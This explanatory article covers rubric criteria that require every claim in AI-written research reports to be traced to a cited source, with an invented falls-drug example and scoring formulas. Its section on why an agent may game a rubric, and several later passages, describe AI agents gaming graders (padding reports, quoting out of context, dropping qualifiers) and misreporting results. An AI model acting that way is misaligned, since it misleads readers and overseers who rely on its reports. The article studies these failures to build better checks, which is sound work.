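# Rubric criteria that require every claim to be traced to a source

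## What it means to require a source for every claim

An evidence-linked criterion is a grading rule that passes a claim only if it cites a source that the grader can open and that supports the claim. Such criteria matter most for long reports written by AI agents, because these reports contain more factual statements than most readers have time to check, and a language model can write a false statement as fluently as a true one. Medical reviewers and encyclopedia editors had worked out many of the rules for requiring sources before AI agents existed.

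### Delegated reports and their graders

In a delegated report task, a person describes what they want to know and an agent does the research and writing. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes the usual sequence. The user describes the outcome, and the software proposes a research plan that the user can change. The agent then searches the web and any uploaded files, and produces a structured report with citations or links so the user can check it. A language model that works this way is called a deep research agent, and the finished report is called its deliverable.

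The deliverable is commonly graded with a rubric, a list of requirements, called criteria, that the grader scores separately. For a report on speed limits, one criterion might be that the report gives the number of streets in a trial, and another that it compares at least two towns. The grader may be a person or a language model. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training deep research agents, reproduces the instructions for a model grader, which receives the question, the answer and a single criterion, and must judge only how well the answer satisfies that criterion.

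Most benchmarks rely on model graders because experts cost too much. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepResearch RewardBench* that the reports being graded are long, dense and specialised, and that training a model takes far more judgments than experts could affordably supply.

What a grader can check depends on what it can see. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), the model grader reads the report without web access, so its rule on factual and citation accuracy covers only errors that show in the text or contradict common knowledge. Suppose a report gives a fall in injuries as 30% when the true figure is 13%. Neither a model nor a person could detect the error from the report alone, because the sentence reads well, the number is plausible and a link follows it. *CompareDR* (2026), another scheme for grading such reports, explicitly warns its model grader that web addresses in a report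 "are not proof of factual support".

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) tests this weakness directly. It uses generated reports for 750 questions and a corrupted copy of each, with three to five facts (names, dates, years, negations) swapped for plausible falsehoods. The same model grader scored both versions. It failed to score the true version higher in 99 of the 750 pairs (13.2%) when the rubrics were derived from the question alone, and in 46 (6.1%) when they were built around specific evidence. Guessing would have failed about half the time, so even the question-only rubrics helped considerably. But in ordinary grading there is no uncorrupted copy to compare against, and a slightly lower score does not show the reader which facts are wrong.

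In *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, Wu (2026) split reports into claims and checked each against the evidence the agent had retrieved. Strong systems left out key evidence and credited claims to the wrong sources even when their rubric scores remained steady.

### Four questions about a cited claim

Suppose a town council asks an agent whether to lower the speed limit on residential streets. The report states that a limit of 20 miles an hour cut serious injuries by 30%, and it quotes an evaluation by the transport ministry. A sceptical councillor could ask four different things, and each can go wrong on its own:

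1. Does the source exist? Perhaps the link is dead and the ministry never published an evaluation.
2. Does it contain the quoted words? Perhaps the evaluation is real, but the sentence in quotation marks appears nowhere in it.
3. Do those words support the claim? Perhaps the evaluation does say that serious injuries fell by 30%, but on streets where the council had also built speed bumps. The passage then fails to establish that the limit made the difference.
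4. Is the claim true? Perhaps the evaluation says outright that the limit cut injuries by 30%, but its authors used police records that missed many injuries, and the real fall was much smaller.

Evidence-linked criteria address the first three. A passage supports a claim here if, read in its context, it establishes the whole claim. The claim can still be false, because a source can be wrong. A true statement that the agent wrote from memory, with no source attached, fails the criteria.

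The criteria leave out truth for a practical reason. A program can often check whether a page opens and whether it contains a given string of words. Graders have to read to judge whether a source supports a claim, and they sometimes get it wrong, but they need only the report and the source. Finding out whether the speed limit prevented injuries could take another study. If a grader has confirmed the first three points and the claim turns out to be false, the councillor at least knows which document was wrong.

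### Earlier forms of the requirement

Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has its reviewers judge how far flaws in each trial may have skewed the results. They use a form that a working group developed between 2005 and 2007. For each possible source of bias, such as how investigators assigned patients to treatments, the reviewer rates the risk as low, high or unclear and records the support for that judgment. Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017) write in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies* that the support "should include verbatim quotes from reports or correspondence" where appropriate. Reviewers may add or substitute a summary of known facts or their own comment, and they must make clear where the information came from.

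The same chapter has fictional entries showing that a genuine quotation can leave open whether a trial was random. Several of them use the same quotation, "patients were randomly allocated". In one, the reviewer comments that the investigators probably did randomise, because their earlier reports clearly describe random sequences. In another, the reviewer concludes that they probably did not, because the same team had used the phrase for a trial that simply alternated patients between groups. In a third, the investigators reveal in a letter that they assigned patients by day of treatment, and the reviewer enters "not randomized". Each written comment lets a second reader see why the reviewer did or did not accept the quotation as evidence that the trial was random.

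The current version of the form has reviewers answer a fixed series of factual questions before they reach a judgment. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, tell reviewers to use brief, direct quotations from the study report "whenever possible", which is firmer than the older wording, "where appropriate". Cochrane also requires reviewers to justify each judgment and at least two people to apply the form independently.

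Anyone can write a Wikipedia article, so readers have no reason to trust the writer. Wikipedia's verifiability policy therefore requires that other people be able to check that the information comes from a reliable source. Editors may not add something they are certain is true until a reliable source has published it. An earlier version of the policy described the threshold for inclusion as "verifiability, not truth". Whoever adds or restores material has the burden of proof and must meet it with an inline citation, ideally with a page number, to a source that "directly supports" the text. A footnote explains that this means the information must be explicitly present in the source.

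The policy requires all material to be verifiable, but editors have to supply a citation only for quotations, for material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, and for contentious material about living or recently dead people. A rubric that demands a source for every substantive claim is stricter, because each claim needs a source even if no one has challenged it. This makes sense when the writer is an agent and no community of editors is checking the page.

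*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formally defined this idea as "Attributable to Identified Sources", a standard for measuring how often language models make things up. In the simplest case, a system produces a statement *s* at time *t* and supplies some parts *P* of a body of documents, for instance one paragraph of an encyclopedia. The statement is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". The time matters because a hearer can't fully interpret a statement such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" without knowing when it was made.

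Most sentences also depend on the sentences around them. If a system has been discussing Harrison's first solo album and adds "he was 25 years old", nobody can test those words alone. The full definition therefore requires that the sentence be understandable in its context, and it applies the test to a version rewritten to stand alone, such as "Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out". That version passes if the source paragraph gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, although the hearer has to do the subtraction.

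Rashkin and colleagues turned this into a procedure for human raters. The rater first sees the output without the source and decides whether it is understandable. Hiding the source was crucial because it kept raters strict about vague wording. The rater then sees the source and decides whether it supports all of the information in the output. The whole output is "not fully attributable" if even one span is misleadingly worded, leaves out important context or slightly changes a detail. The raters did not judge whether the output was factually correct. The framework takes the source as given and leaves its quality to other measures. The same distinction separates the councillor's third question from the fourth.

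In these studies people checked text after a model had written it. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system with the requirement built in. GopherCite answered a question with a short claim, the title of a web document and a quotation from that document. Software kept the quotations exact by letting the model, whenever it was quoting, produce only text that occurred in the retrieved document. Without that constraint, and after a brief round of training, the largest model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time. Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the raters' preferences, then used its scores both to train GopherCite and to pick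 the best of many candidate answers.

Raters judged the answers from the best versions of GopherCite both plausible and supported on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. When the system declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions where the reward model's scores were lowest, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, raters judged 59.3% of one version's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted exactly from a real page about the company's slogan, which the raters accepted as support.

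What was a research project in 2022 is now an ordinary product feature. TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) compares the four services' research modes, which all produce long reports, often with citations.

### Why an agent may game a rubric

Developers use rubrics to train agents as well as to evaluate finished ones. In both *Dr.Credit* and *DEEPRUBRIC*, the grader's verdicts contribute to the reward used to train the agent. The agent writes several reports, the grader scores them, and training makes the habits that led to higher scores more frequent. Those habits may include careful reading, but they may also include anything else that happened to raise the score, and the training process can't distinguish between them because it receives only the score. Gaming, in this sense, means raising the score without producing the quality that the criterion was meant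 to measure, whether or not there is any intention to deceive. It can also happen without training, when a developer generates many reports and keeps the one with the highest score.

People created a similar problem long before language models did. Higgins and colleagues discourage rating medical trials on numerical scales, partly because such scales often gave points for reporting a method, such as how investigators allocated patients, even if the method was inappropriate. A trial with poor methods could therefore score well if its report described them clearly.

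Requiring a source for every claim stops an agent from getting a high score in the crudest way, by confidently stating an invented figure. The agent is still under pressure to pass the check in the easiest way available, and it can pad a report with safe claims or quote a source out of context while keeping every citation formally in order. GopherCite's training left room for out-of-context quotation because the reward model was given only the chosen quotation, not the rest of the document.

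The Red Bull answer shows a subtler problem caused by the requirement itself. Menick and colleagues observe that if no document in the search results states that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, a truthful answer has nothing to quote, while the slogan is easy to find and looks enough like support for a rater to accept it. Requiring a quote therefore favors the wrong answer in this case. They suggest that letting the model also argue from common sense could ease the problem, though this would mean accepting some claims that the grader cannot check against a source.

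## How an evidence-linked criterion is written

An evidence-linked criterion can be as short as one sentence. *GANDR* (2026) describes a system that drafts legal memos and audits their claims. One of its scoring rules is for the part of a memo that applies the law to the facts, where every claim must end with an inline citation to an authority that supports it. A lawyer would know roughly how to apply this rule, but the grader must still decide whether a recommendation counts as a claim, how specific a citation must be, and how much one bad citation among forty should lower the score. Two graders who decide these points differently will give the same memo different scores. GANDR uses the scores only to phrase instructions for rewriting, so these differences matter little there. A criterion used to rank or train agents has to be more specific.

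### An invented example: the falls drug

The drug, the trial and the report in this example are all invented. The trial report contains this sentence:

> In adults over 65 the drug reduced falls by 12% at six months; no effect was seen at twelve months.

A health service asks an agent whether to pay for the drug, and the agent's report says:

> The drug reduces falls by 12% and is cheaper than physiotherapy, so health services should fund it.

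The rubric for the report includes the following criterion, worth ten points.

> Every substantive claim in the report must point to a source that the grader can open and that supports the claim. A claim is substantive if it gives a number, asserts an effect or a comparison, or serves as a reason for a recommendation. The agent submits a table with one row for each substantive claim and each recommendation. If a substantive claim has no row, the grader adds one and fails it. A factual claim needs a link to a dated document, a locator (the page, section or table cell) and an exact quotation that includes any nearby words limiting the finding to a group, place or period. A claim taken from a dataset needs the dataset's version, the query and the value returned. A calculated claim needs the formula and a source for each input. A factual claim passes if the source opens, the quotation is at the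 locator, and the passage, read in context, supports the whole claim. An inference needs no source of its own, but it must list the rows it rests on, and it passes if those rows pass and the conclusion follows from them. A recommendation must also list its rows, but the grader does not look for a source that makes the same recommendation. The score is ten points multiplied by the share of facts and inferences that pass, minus five points for each quotation that does not occur in its source, with a minimum of zero. A recommendation that rests on a failed row earns no credit under any other criterion.

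The agent submits this claim table with its report:

| Row | Claim | Kind | Source and locator | Quotation or basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The drug reduces falls by 12%. | Fact | Trial report, results section, second paragraph | "the drug reduced falls by 12% at six months" |
| 2 | The drug is cheaper than physiotherapy. | Fact | None | None |
| 3 | Health services should fund the drug. | Recommendation | Not required | Rows 1 and 2 |

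The grader finds the quoted words in the trial report at the location given in the table. Row 1 still fails because the claim omits the age group and the six months, and the quotation stops just before the trial's finding of no effect at twelve months. Row 2 fails because it has no source, although the drug may well be cheaper. The recommendation in Row 3 gets no credit because it depends on both failed rows, so the criterion scores zero out of ten.

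The agent could fix row 1 by writing that in adults over 65, the drug reduced falls by 12% at six months, but no effect was observed at twelve months. That claim would pass and bring the score to five. It would also make the recommendation look much weaker, which the health service would want to know before spending any money.

### Which claims need a row

The second clause of the invented criterion is there because the agent fills in the table. If the agent could choose its own rows, it could leave out the price claim, fix row 1 and score ten out of ten. Splitting a report into claims is hard, but whoever does it, the agent being assessed should not make the final decision on which claims are counted.

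Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, deal with this by having a program do the counting. Their workflow uses language models to help write research papers, and they fixed in advance what they would measure and how. Each outward-facing claim gets an entry in a claim–evidence index, much like the table above. The entry must link to at least one piece of evidence and trace it through its location and any formula and parameters to the source itself. A rule-based parser then marks the sentences that should have an entry, so unregistered claims are detected automatically. Because the parser can miss difficult claims, Zhou and Yu also require people to audit how many it misses.

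An evidence-linked criterion distinguishes several failures that a single citation score would combine. An author may not have registered a claim, may have registered it without linking evidence, or may have linked evidence that no longer matches the record. Even a claim with none of these problems can rest on evidence too weak to establish it, and someone has to read the source to find that out.

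Two of Zhou and Yu's smaller rules deserve copying. First, when there is nothing to count, the result is "UNDEFINED" rather than 100%, so a report that makes no substantive claims cannot get a perfect score for supporting them. Second, the specification of every measure must state in advance how someone could inflate it. Zhou and Yu tested the workflow on their own laboratory's projects without a control group, and they do not claim that it improves the research.

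A table drawn from a report cannot show what the report left out. If the agent had never mentioned price, row 2 would not exist and nothing would fail. Benchmark designers usually handle omissions by listing beforehand what a good report should contain. *DRACO* (2026) does this for 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity's research service. For each task, an expert spent 45 to 60 minutes drafting a rubric with help from a language model, and a second expert reviewed it. If Perplexity's own agent then scored above 90%, the rubric went back to the first expert, which happened for about 45% of the tasks. Writing criteria by hand is slow. It took more than 2,800 hours for *ResearchRubrics*, another benchmark.

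The finished DRACO rubrics average 39.3 criteria per task. About half, 20.5, check that the report correctly states particular facts. Only 4.8 concern citations, and the benchmark describes this group as "Citations to primary source documents", which refers to the kind of document a report cites. The falls report cites the trial itself, so it could satisfy such a criterion while overstating the trial's result. It would lose points for the overstatement only if an expert had written a separate criterion about the twelve-month finding, or one penalising unsupported claims.

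*DEEPRUBRIC* attaches the sources to the criteria instead. Its pipeline starts from a topic, has a language model propose narrower questions, and retrieves documents for each. The model keeps only the questions that can be answered from the documents, then repeats these steps to build a tree of questions with a maximum depth of three. The most specific questions become criteria. The model writes the research task last, from the same tree, so that the task matches the rubric. Each criterion has a statement to check, a set of supporting documents, a type (factual or logical) and a weight between 0 and 1. A second model checks each task and its rubric, and keeps, revises or drops the pair. Of roughly 10,000 pairs, 9,064 remained.

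Linking a criterion to evidence protects against a grader demanding facts that nobody can source, a real risk when a model writes rubrics from the question alone. It does much less to show where the agent got its facts. The grader checks whether the report satisfies the criterion, so an agent that remembered the right fact could pass without citing a source. *DEEPRUBRIC* scores citations separately for that reason.

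### What counts as a source

A link to a 90-page trial report identifies a source but leaves the grader to search 90 pages for one sentence. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller record. It is part of their Auditable Autonomous Research standard, which defines and measures how easily a reader can check an agent's claims. Each source entry contains an identifier, a web address or permanent document number, an excerpt and a timestamp. The excerpt saves the grader from searching, and the timestamp matters because web pages change.

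Zhou and Yu are stricter about change. They accept a source only if it is a stored file whose digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents, still matches the one on record, or an external reference with a locator and a date. They report sources that are awaiting verification or have failed it separately from valid ones, because a combined rate would hide the cases a reader most needs to see.

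Numbers need especially precise locators. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents and found 53 that the cited results did not support. Of these numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic, and six were not in the files. Some papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or credited the proposed model with the baseline's result. The samples were not representative, but after reweighting to the full population of claims, numbers taken from the wrong source still made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

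Finding "12%" somewhere in the trial report would prove very little, because the report might give 12% as the reduction in falls in one table and as the share of patients who dropped out in another. The locator should therefore identify the row, column, group and time point.

A dataset or a calculation has no sentence to quote, so the agent has to record what it did. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) describes a suitable format. Each claim has a list of evidence, which can include measurements, tables, code output or earlier claims. The claim can also have a record of which field the agent read, which value it extracted, what comparison it made and why the evidence is relevant. A verifier then marks the claim as supported, unsupported, contradicted or in need of human review.

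For row 2 of the falls table, an agent that had to write out the formula and its inputs would have to choose a period over which to compare costs. If a price list put the drug at £20 a month and a course of physiotherapy at £150, the drug would be cheaper over six months (£120) but not over twelve (£240). The agent could not simply say, as the report does, that the drug "is cheaper". The claim would hold if the agent chose six months, the period in which the trial found a benefit.

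Sometimes one claim needs several sources. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing a sentence that has two clauses and two sources. The sources should jointly support both clauses, and each should contribute something. *Dr.Credit* has its grader check multiple cited pages individually and together. In the falls report, checking each clause would show that a single citation to the trial, placed at the end of the sentence, does not cover the price comparison, although it would appear to.

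When the model grader in *CompareDR* asks for an outside check on a report, it must copy the relevant passage exactly, in one unbroken piece, including any qualifications. Software then attaches the whole paragraph or table row. The invented criterion applies a similar rule to the agent's quotations from its sources. In the falls example, attaching the rest of the sentence would have exposed the problem with row 1.

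### Inferences and recommendations

A trial cannot establish by itself that a health service should fund a drug, because that also depends on the budget, what else the money could buy and how much the service values preventing a fall. If a criterion required a source for the recommendation, the agent would have to find a document that already made it, perhaps a manufacturer's press release. The citation would satisfy the criterion, but the reader would be worse off than with an argument set out openly.

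*CompareDR* exempts recommendations and explicitly hypothetical assumptions from outside checks. This is sensible, but the exemption must not extend to factual claims inside a recommendation. Otherwise, an agent could write "health services should fund this cheaper alternative to physiotherapy" and the price claim would go unchecked. Whoever splits the report into claims has to list the price claim separately so that it gets checked.

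A simple way to separate sourced claims from inferences is to label each claim. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for drafting scientific manuscripts, uses the labels "grounded_fact" and "inference". A claim from the literature counts as grounded if the supplied papers support it. Statements that come directly from the manuscript's owner, such as the system's name and the target journal, also count as grounded. The description of the system as an expert system counts as an inference, drawn partly from the target journal and partly from the system's approval steps. The "inference" label shows the reader that a claim goes beyond the sources, but on its own it doesn't show whether the claim goes too far.

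Rasheed and colleagues would also have the agent record its reasoning. In their standard, the report comes with a graph that connects sources to claims through reasoning steps, each labelled as deduction, induction or synthesis. Every link has a type, which shows whether one item supports, contradicts or refines another, or is a prerequisite for it. A reader who doubts a recommendation can follow the links back to the sentences it came from.

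For the falls drug, that path would contain a step from "reduced falls in adults over 65 at six months" to "reduces falls", which a reader could see and object to. This would meet Rasheed and colleagues' test for an auditable agent, which is that an independent reviewer can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them. In contrast, they cite evaluations of The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers. It reported that a training method was more efficient although the method had used more computation, and the evaluators needed hours with its code and logs to work out how that had happened.

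Rubrics used in training generally judge reasoning separately from sources. *DEEPRUBRIC* attaches no documents to its logical criteria, because they concern comparison or synthesis across the report. *Dr.Credit* instructs its grader to check that the answer makes the specific comparison or conclusion required, and warns that surface coherence is not enough. This works for judging whether an argument is present and coherent. But a coherent argument from a false premise can score well on a logical criterion, and the answer loses points for the premise only if a factual criterion covers it. The sixth and seventh clauses of the invented criterion link the reasoning to its sources, so that the recommendation to fund the drug fails if its premises fail.

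### Turning verdicts into a score

The simplest score is the share of claims that pass, but a share can be calculated in more than one way, as two of the four measures in the Auditable Autonomous Research standard show. Provenance coverage is the share of all claims that have a complete path back to sources. Provenance soundness covers only pairs of a claim and a source it cites. Each pair gets a value *v* between 0 and 1 for how strongly the source entails the claim, and soundness is the share of pairs in which *v* exceeds a threshold chosen for the field.

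In the falls report with row 1 repaired and row 2 still lacking a source, one of the two factual claims has a path to a source, so coverage is 50%. The report's only citation supports its claim, so soundness is 100%. Anyone who saw only the soundness figure would think the report had no flaws. The scores also depend on the threshold. If the original row 1 got a value of 0.6 for being mostly right, it would pass at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

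The third measure, contradiction transparency, is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate all three measures with an agent that retrieves four sources and makes three claims about whether letting language models look up documents improves their accuracy. A version that doesn't show its reasoning scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency, because it discloses neither of the two conflicts between its sources. A version with explicit reasoning scores 1 on all three. Since this is an illustration rather than an experiment, it shows how the measures behave but not how much explicit reasoning would help a real agent.

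Contradiction transparency would also miss the problem in the falls report, because the formula counts pairs of sources that disagree about the same thing. The six-month and twelve-month results appear in one sentence of a single source, so the soundness check has to catch the omission. The fourth measure, audit effort, is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

Scoring a report by the share of its claims that are traced to a source treats all claims alike, which may be too generous when a conclusion depends on all of them. *HiEviDR-Bench* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses gates. It has 2,000 questions, each with a human-checked graph that links pieces of evidence to intermediate claims and then to a conclusion. A report can earn up to 20 points in each of five areas: report quality, evidence traceability, citations, claims and the answer. Half of the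 traceability score depends on retrieving the key evidence, a quarter on citing it, and a quarter on leaving out irrelevant material.

The last three scores come in sequence. A report gets credit for its citations only if it cites at least one relevant piece of evidence, for its claims only if the cited evidence adequately supports them, and for its answer only if every required claim has support. If it fails one condition, all later scores are zero. The falls report would meet the first condition because it cites the trial, but it would get no credit for its recommendation, however well argued.

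Sun and colleagues tested 16 models and found that only 3.80% to 11.50% of attempts passed the final gate, even though most of the models wrote fluent, well-structured reports. The rates are low partly because a single unsupported claim fails an attempt, but they also show that polished reports often lack a complete chain of evidence. The citation score also penalizes omissions, because it averages over all the evidence in the graph and counts uncited evidence as zero. However, somebody has to build the graph first, and a health service that already had one would have little need for the report.

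Criteria can also penalize faults. In DRACO, criteria such as "includes unsupported claims" have negative weights. A model grader marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of all the positive weights, limited to between 0 and 100%. If the positive weights add up to 200 and a report earns 150 of them, it scores 75%. A fault weighted −50 would lower that score to 50%. A fault weighted −150, the heaviest in DRACO's citation group, would instead lower it to zero.

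DRACO also publishes an unweighted pass rate, in which the same fault would count as one criterion out of roughly 40 and lower the result by about 2.5 percentage points. Penalties therefore let a rubric's writer treat some citation failures as disqualifying, although further faults can't lower a report's score once it has reached zero.

In training, the share of the reward that depends on evidence matters. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives the rubric a weight of 0.5, citation quality and formatting 0.2 each, and the use of search tools 0.1. An agent that cited nothing correctly would directly lose at most a fifth of the reward, the same as for a badly formatted answer. Other training schemes include citation checks in the rubric reward itself. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, also scores evidence separately, using 101 rubric criteria to judge a report's quality and other measurements to verify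 its information. Readers can then see a weak evidence score that averaging with a high score for writing could hide.

### What ordinary rubric scores miss

Wu's audit, ClaimProbe, showed that ordinary scores hide misattributed claims. Crediting a sentence to a different document doesn't make it any less readable or relevant.

*REPORT-OPS* (2026) compares versions of a system that writes reports on high-performance computing. Some versions include an evidence gate, a fixed check that does not rely on a model's judgment. Adding the gate raised the precision of claim support from 40.58% to 90.06%. The pass rate for the reports went from 70.42% to 68.63%, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the pass rate alone would not have shown the improvement in claim support.

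The claim table can also change how an agent writes if the agent fills it in before drafting. An agent that drafts first has to look for support for sentences it has already written. Wu's ClaimWriter settles the claims first and drafts the report from them, and Wu reports that this reduced hallucination by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* describes a related approach in which the agent selects passages from its sources before writing and groups those that together justify a sentence. This makes unsupported additions easier to spot during drafting.

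Selecting passages first can leave out a qualifier. An agent that selected "the drug reduced falls by 12% at six months" and wrote only from those words could produce a sentence that matched its evidence exactly but didn't tell the health service about the result at twelve months.

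## Splitting a report into claims that can be checked

In the falls-drug example, the agent handed over a table of its claims. Most reports are ordinary prose, so the grader has to work out what the claims are before checking them. Whole sentences are too large to check as single claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) studied short biographies written by ChatGPT and found that sentences held 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of them mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. A strict grader would fail a sentence with three correct facts and one wrong one, just as it would fail one that was entirely wrong. A more forgiving grader needs a label such as "partly supported", and people disagree about when to use it.

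The usual solution is decomposition, or splitting the text into atomic claims. Each atomic claim contains one piece of information that a grader can judge supported or unsupported on its own.

### The steps, applied to the falls drug

Suppose the agent has corrected its report on the invented drug, which now says:

> In adults over 65 it reduced falls by 12% at six months, with no effect at twelve months. It is also cheaper than physiotherapy, so health services should fund it.

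A link to the trial report follows the first sentence. A grader would turn this into a list of claims in six steps:

1. **Segment the text.** Software cuts the report into sentences and keeps a few neighbouring sentences with each one for context.
2. **Select what is checkable.** Both sentences state facts. "Health services should fund it" is a recommendation, so the grader judges it by the claims it rests on.
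3. **Resolve ambiguity.** "It" is the drug. "Cheaper" still lacks a time period, so the grader records the doubt.
4. **Split.** The first sentence contains two findings, and the second contains a price comparison.
5. **Make each claim self-contained.** The list now reads: "In adults over 65, the drug reduced falls by 12% at six months"; "In adults over 65, the drug had no effect on falls at twelve months"; "The drug is cheaper than physiotherapy."
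6. **Attach the citation.** The two findings get the link to the trial report. The price comparison gets nothing.

The age group appears only once in the report but has to appear in both findings on the list. A grader can easily drop a qualifier when splitting the report, for example by writing "In adults over 65, the drug reduced falls by 12%." If it then reads the trial strictly, it fails the claim, and the agent loses marks for an overstatement it never made. If it reads the trial leniently, it passes the claim, and anyone who relies on the list believes that the benefit lasts.

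A grader can also make the opposite mistake. The agent's original report left out the six months, and a grader that had already read the trial might add them while rewriting the claim. It would then pass a sentence that would still mislead the health service. The grader should therefore list the report's claims before opening the sources.

### Counting supported claims

Most later systems build on FActScore. Min and colleagues asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A language model proposed a split of each biography into atomic facts, and human annotators corrected it. Other annotators then compared each fact with English Wikipedia. The score for one text is its precision:

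> precision = number of atomic facts that the source supports ÷ number of atomic facts in the text

A system's score is the average over all its texts, excluding those where it declined to answer. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Min and colleagues also built an automated version, in which a language model splits each text into claims and checks them.

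The FActScore formula assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, repeats these assumptions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting them. A report that recommends a drug does not, because the formula would give the finding of no effect at twelve months the same weight as the year the trial began.

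A model can also raise its precision by writing fewer facts or declining to answer more often, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE, 2024), which checks claims with a language model and Google Search, comes with a measure called F1@K that takes length into account. *HalluLens* (2025) explains that F1@K combines precision with a form of recall based on the length that people prefer. Ordinary recall would require a list of everything the text should say. F1@K uses a number, *K*, instead and gives full recall to any text with at least *K* supported claims.

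If a text makes *N* claims and the grader finds support for *S* of them, then:

> *P* = *S* / *N*
>
> *R* = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is greater than *K*
>
> F1@K = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* is 0

If *K* = 64 and 36 of a report's 40 claims have support, precision is 36/40 = 0.90 and recall is 36/64 = 0.5625, so F1@64 is 1.0125/1.4625, or about 0.69. A shorter report with support for all ten of its claims has a precision of 1 and a recall of 10/64, or about 0.16, so its F1@64 is about 0.27. F1@64 therefore ranks the longer report well above the shorter one, the reverse of the order FActScore would give.

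The score depends heavily on the choice of *K*. At *K* = 178, the same longer report would score only 0.33. The results that *HalluLens* quotes show the same effect, with GPT-4 Turbo scoring 95.0 at *K* = 64 and 66.4 at *K* = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but an F1@64 of only 73.5.

F1@K also does not measure whether the claims are relevant. A report on the falls drug would get full recall for sixty-four supported facts about the history of physiotherapy, so an agent can still raise its score by adding irrelevant facts.

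FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia and SAFE checks them against Google search results, so a claim can pass even if the report cites nothing or cites the wrong document. An evidence-linked criterion would fail such a claim, so its grader also has to attach the report's citations to the claims they are meant to support.

### Choosing which statements to check

Almost every sentence in a biography states a fact, but other kinds of writing mix facts with advice, opinions and comparisons. A splitter that extracts everything from them produces claims that nobody can check. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE has this problem because it reuses FActScore's splitting instructions. SAFE then rewrites vague references and removes claims it rates as irrelevant. These steps add time and cost, and the relevance check sometimes removes claims that a grader could have verified.

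SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" from one text. From another, it extracted four overlapping claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. If the last claim is wrong, the other three can still reduce its effect on the score.

VeriScore, Song and colleagues' alternative, extracts only verifiable claims. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state "with all necessary modifiers", such as a time or a place. The model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns with names. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which aims to speed up the method, keeps the same definition of a verifiable claim.

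The rule allows some long claims. One of Song and colleagues' examples is that the impeachment of Andrew Johnson set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreement. Splitting this into "Andrew Johnson was impeached" and "impeachment is for serious misconduct" would lose the main point, that his impeachment set the precedent.

VeriScore uses F1@K but sets *K* separately for each kind of task, as the median number of claims extracted from all the models' responses. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, instead describes *K* as the median number of supported claims. Under either definition, *K* depends on which models are compared, so adding several long-winded models can lower the score of an unchanged text.

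Three raters compared lists of claims from VeriScore and SAFE, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. However, Song and colleagues had asked them to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. The raters did not check how much VeriScore had left out, which matters more for a criterion that requires every claim to be traced to a source.

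### Keeping the context a claim needs

In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) measured those omissions and proposed another system, Claimify. It takes a question and an answer, splits the answer into sentences, and passes each sentence through three stages.

In the selection stage, a language model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and, if so, removes the rest. In the disambiguation stage, it looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. The model resolves the ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning, given the question and the surrounding text.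 Otherwise Claimify discards the sentence. In the decomposition stage, the model splits what remains into separate claims and puts inferred context in brackets so that the grader can see which words were inferred, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]."

Discarding an ambiguous sentence makes sense if the aim is to avoid checking a claim the writer never made, but in a graded report it would also let an agent escape scrutiny by being vague. Claimify might well discard the whole sentence about the price of the falls drug because "cheaper" has no time period. Under an evidence-linked criterion, that sentence should fail, or at least go to a person for review.

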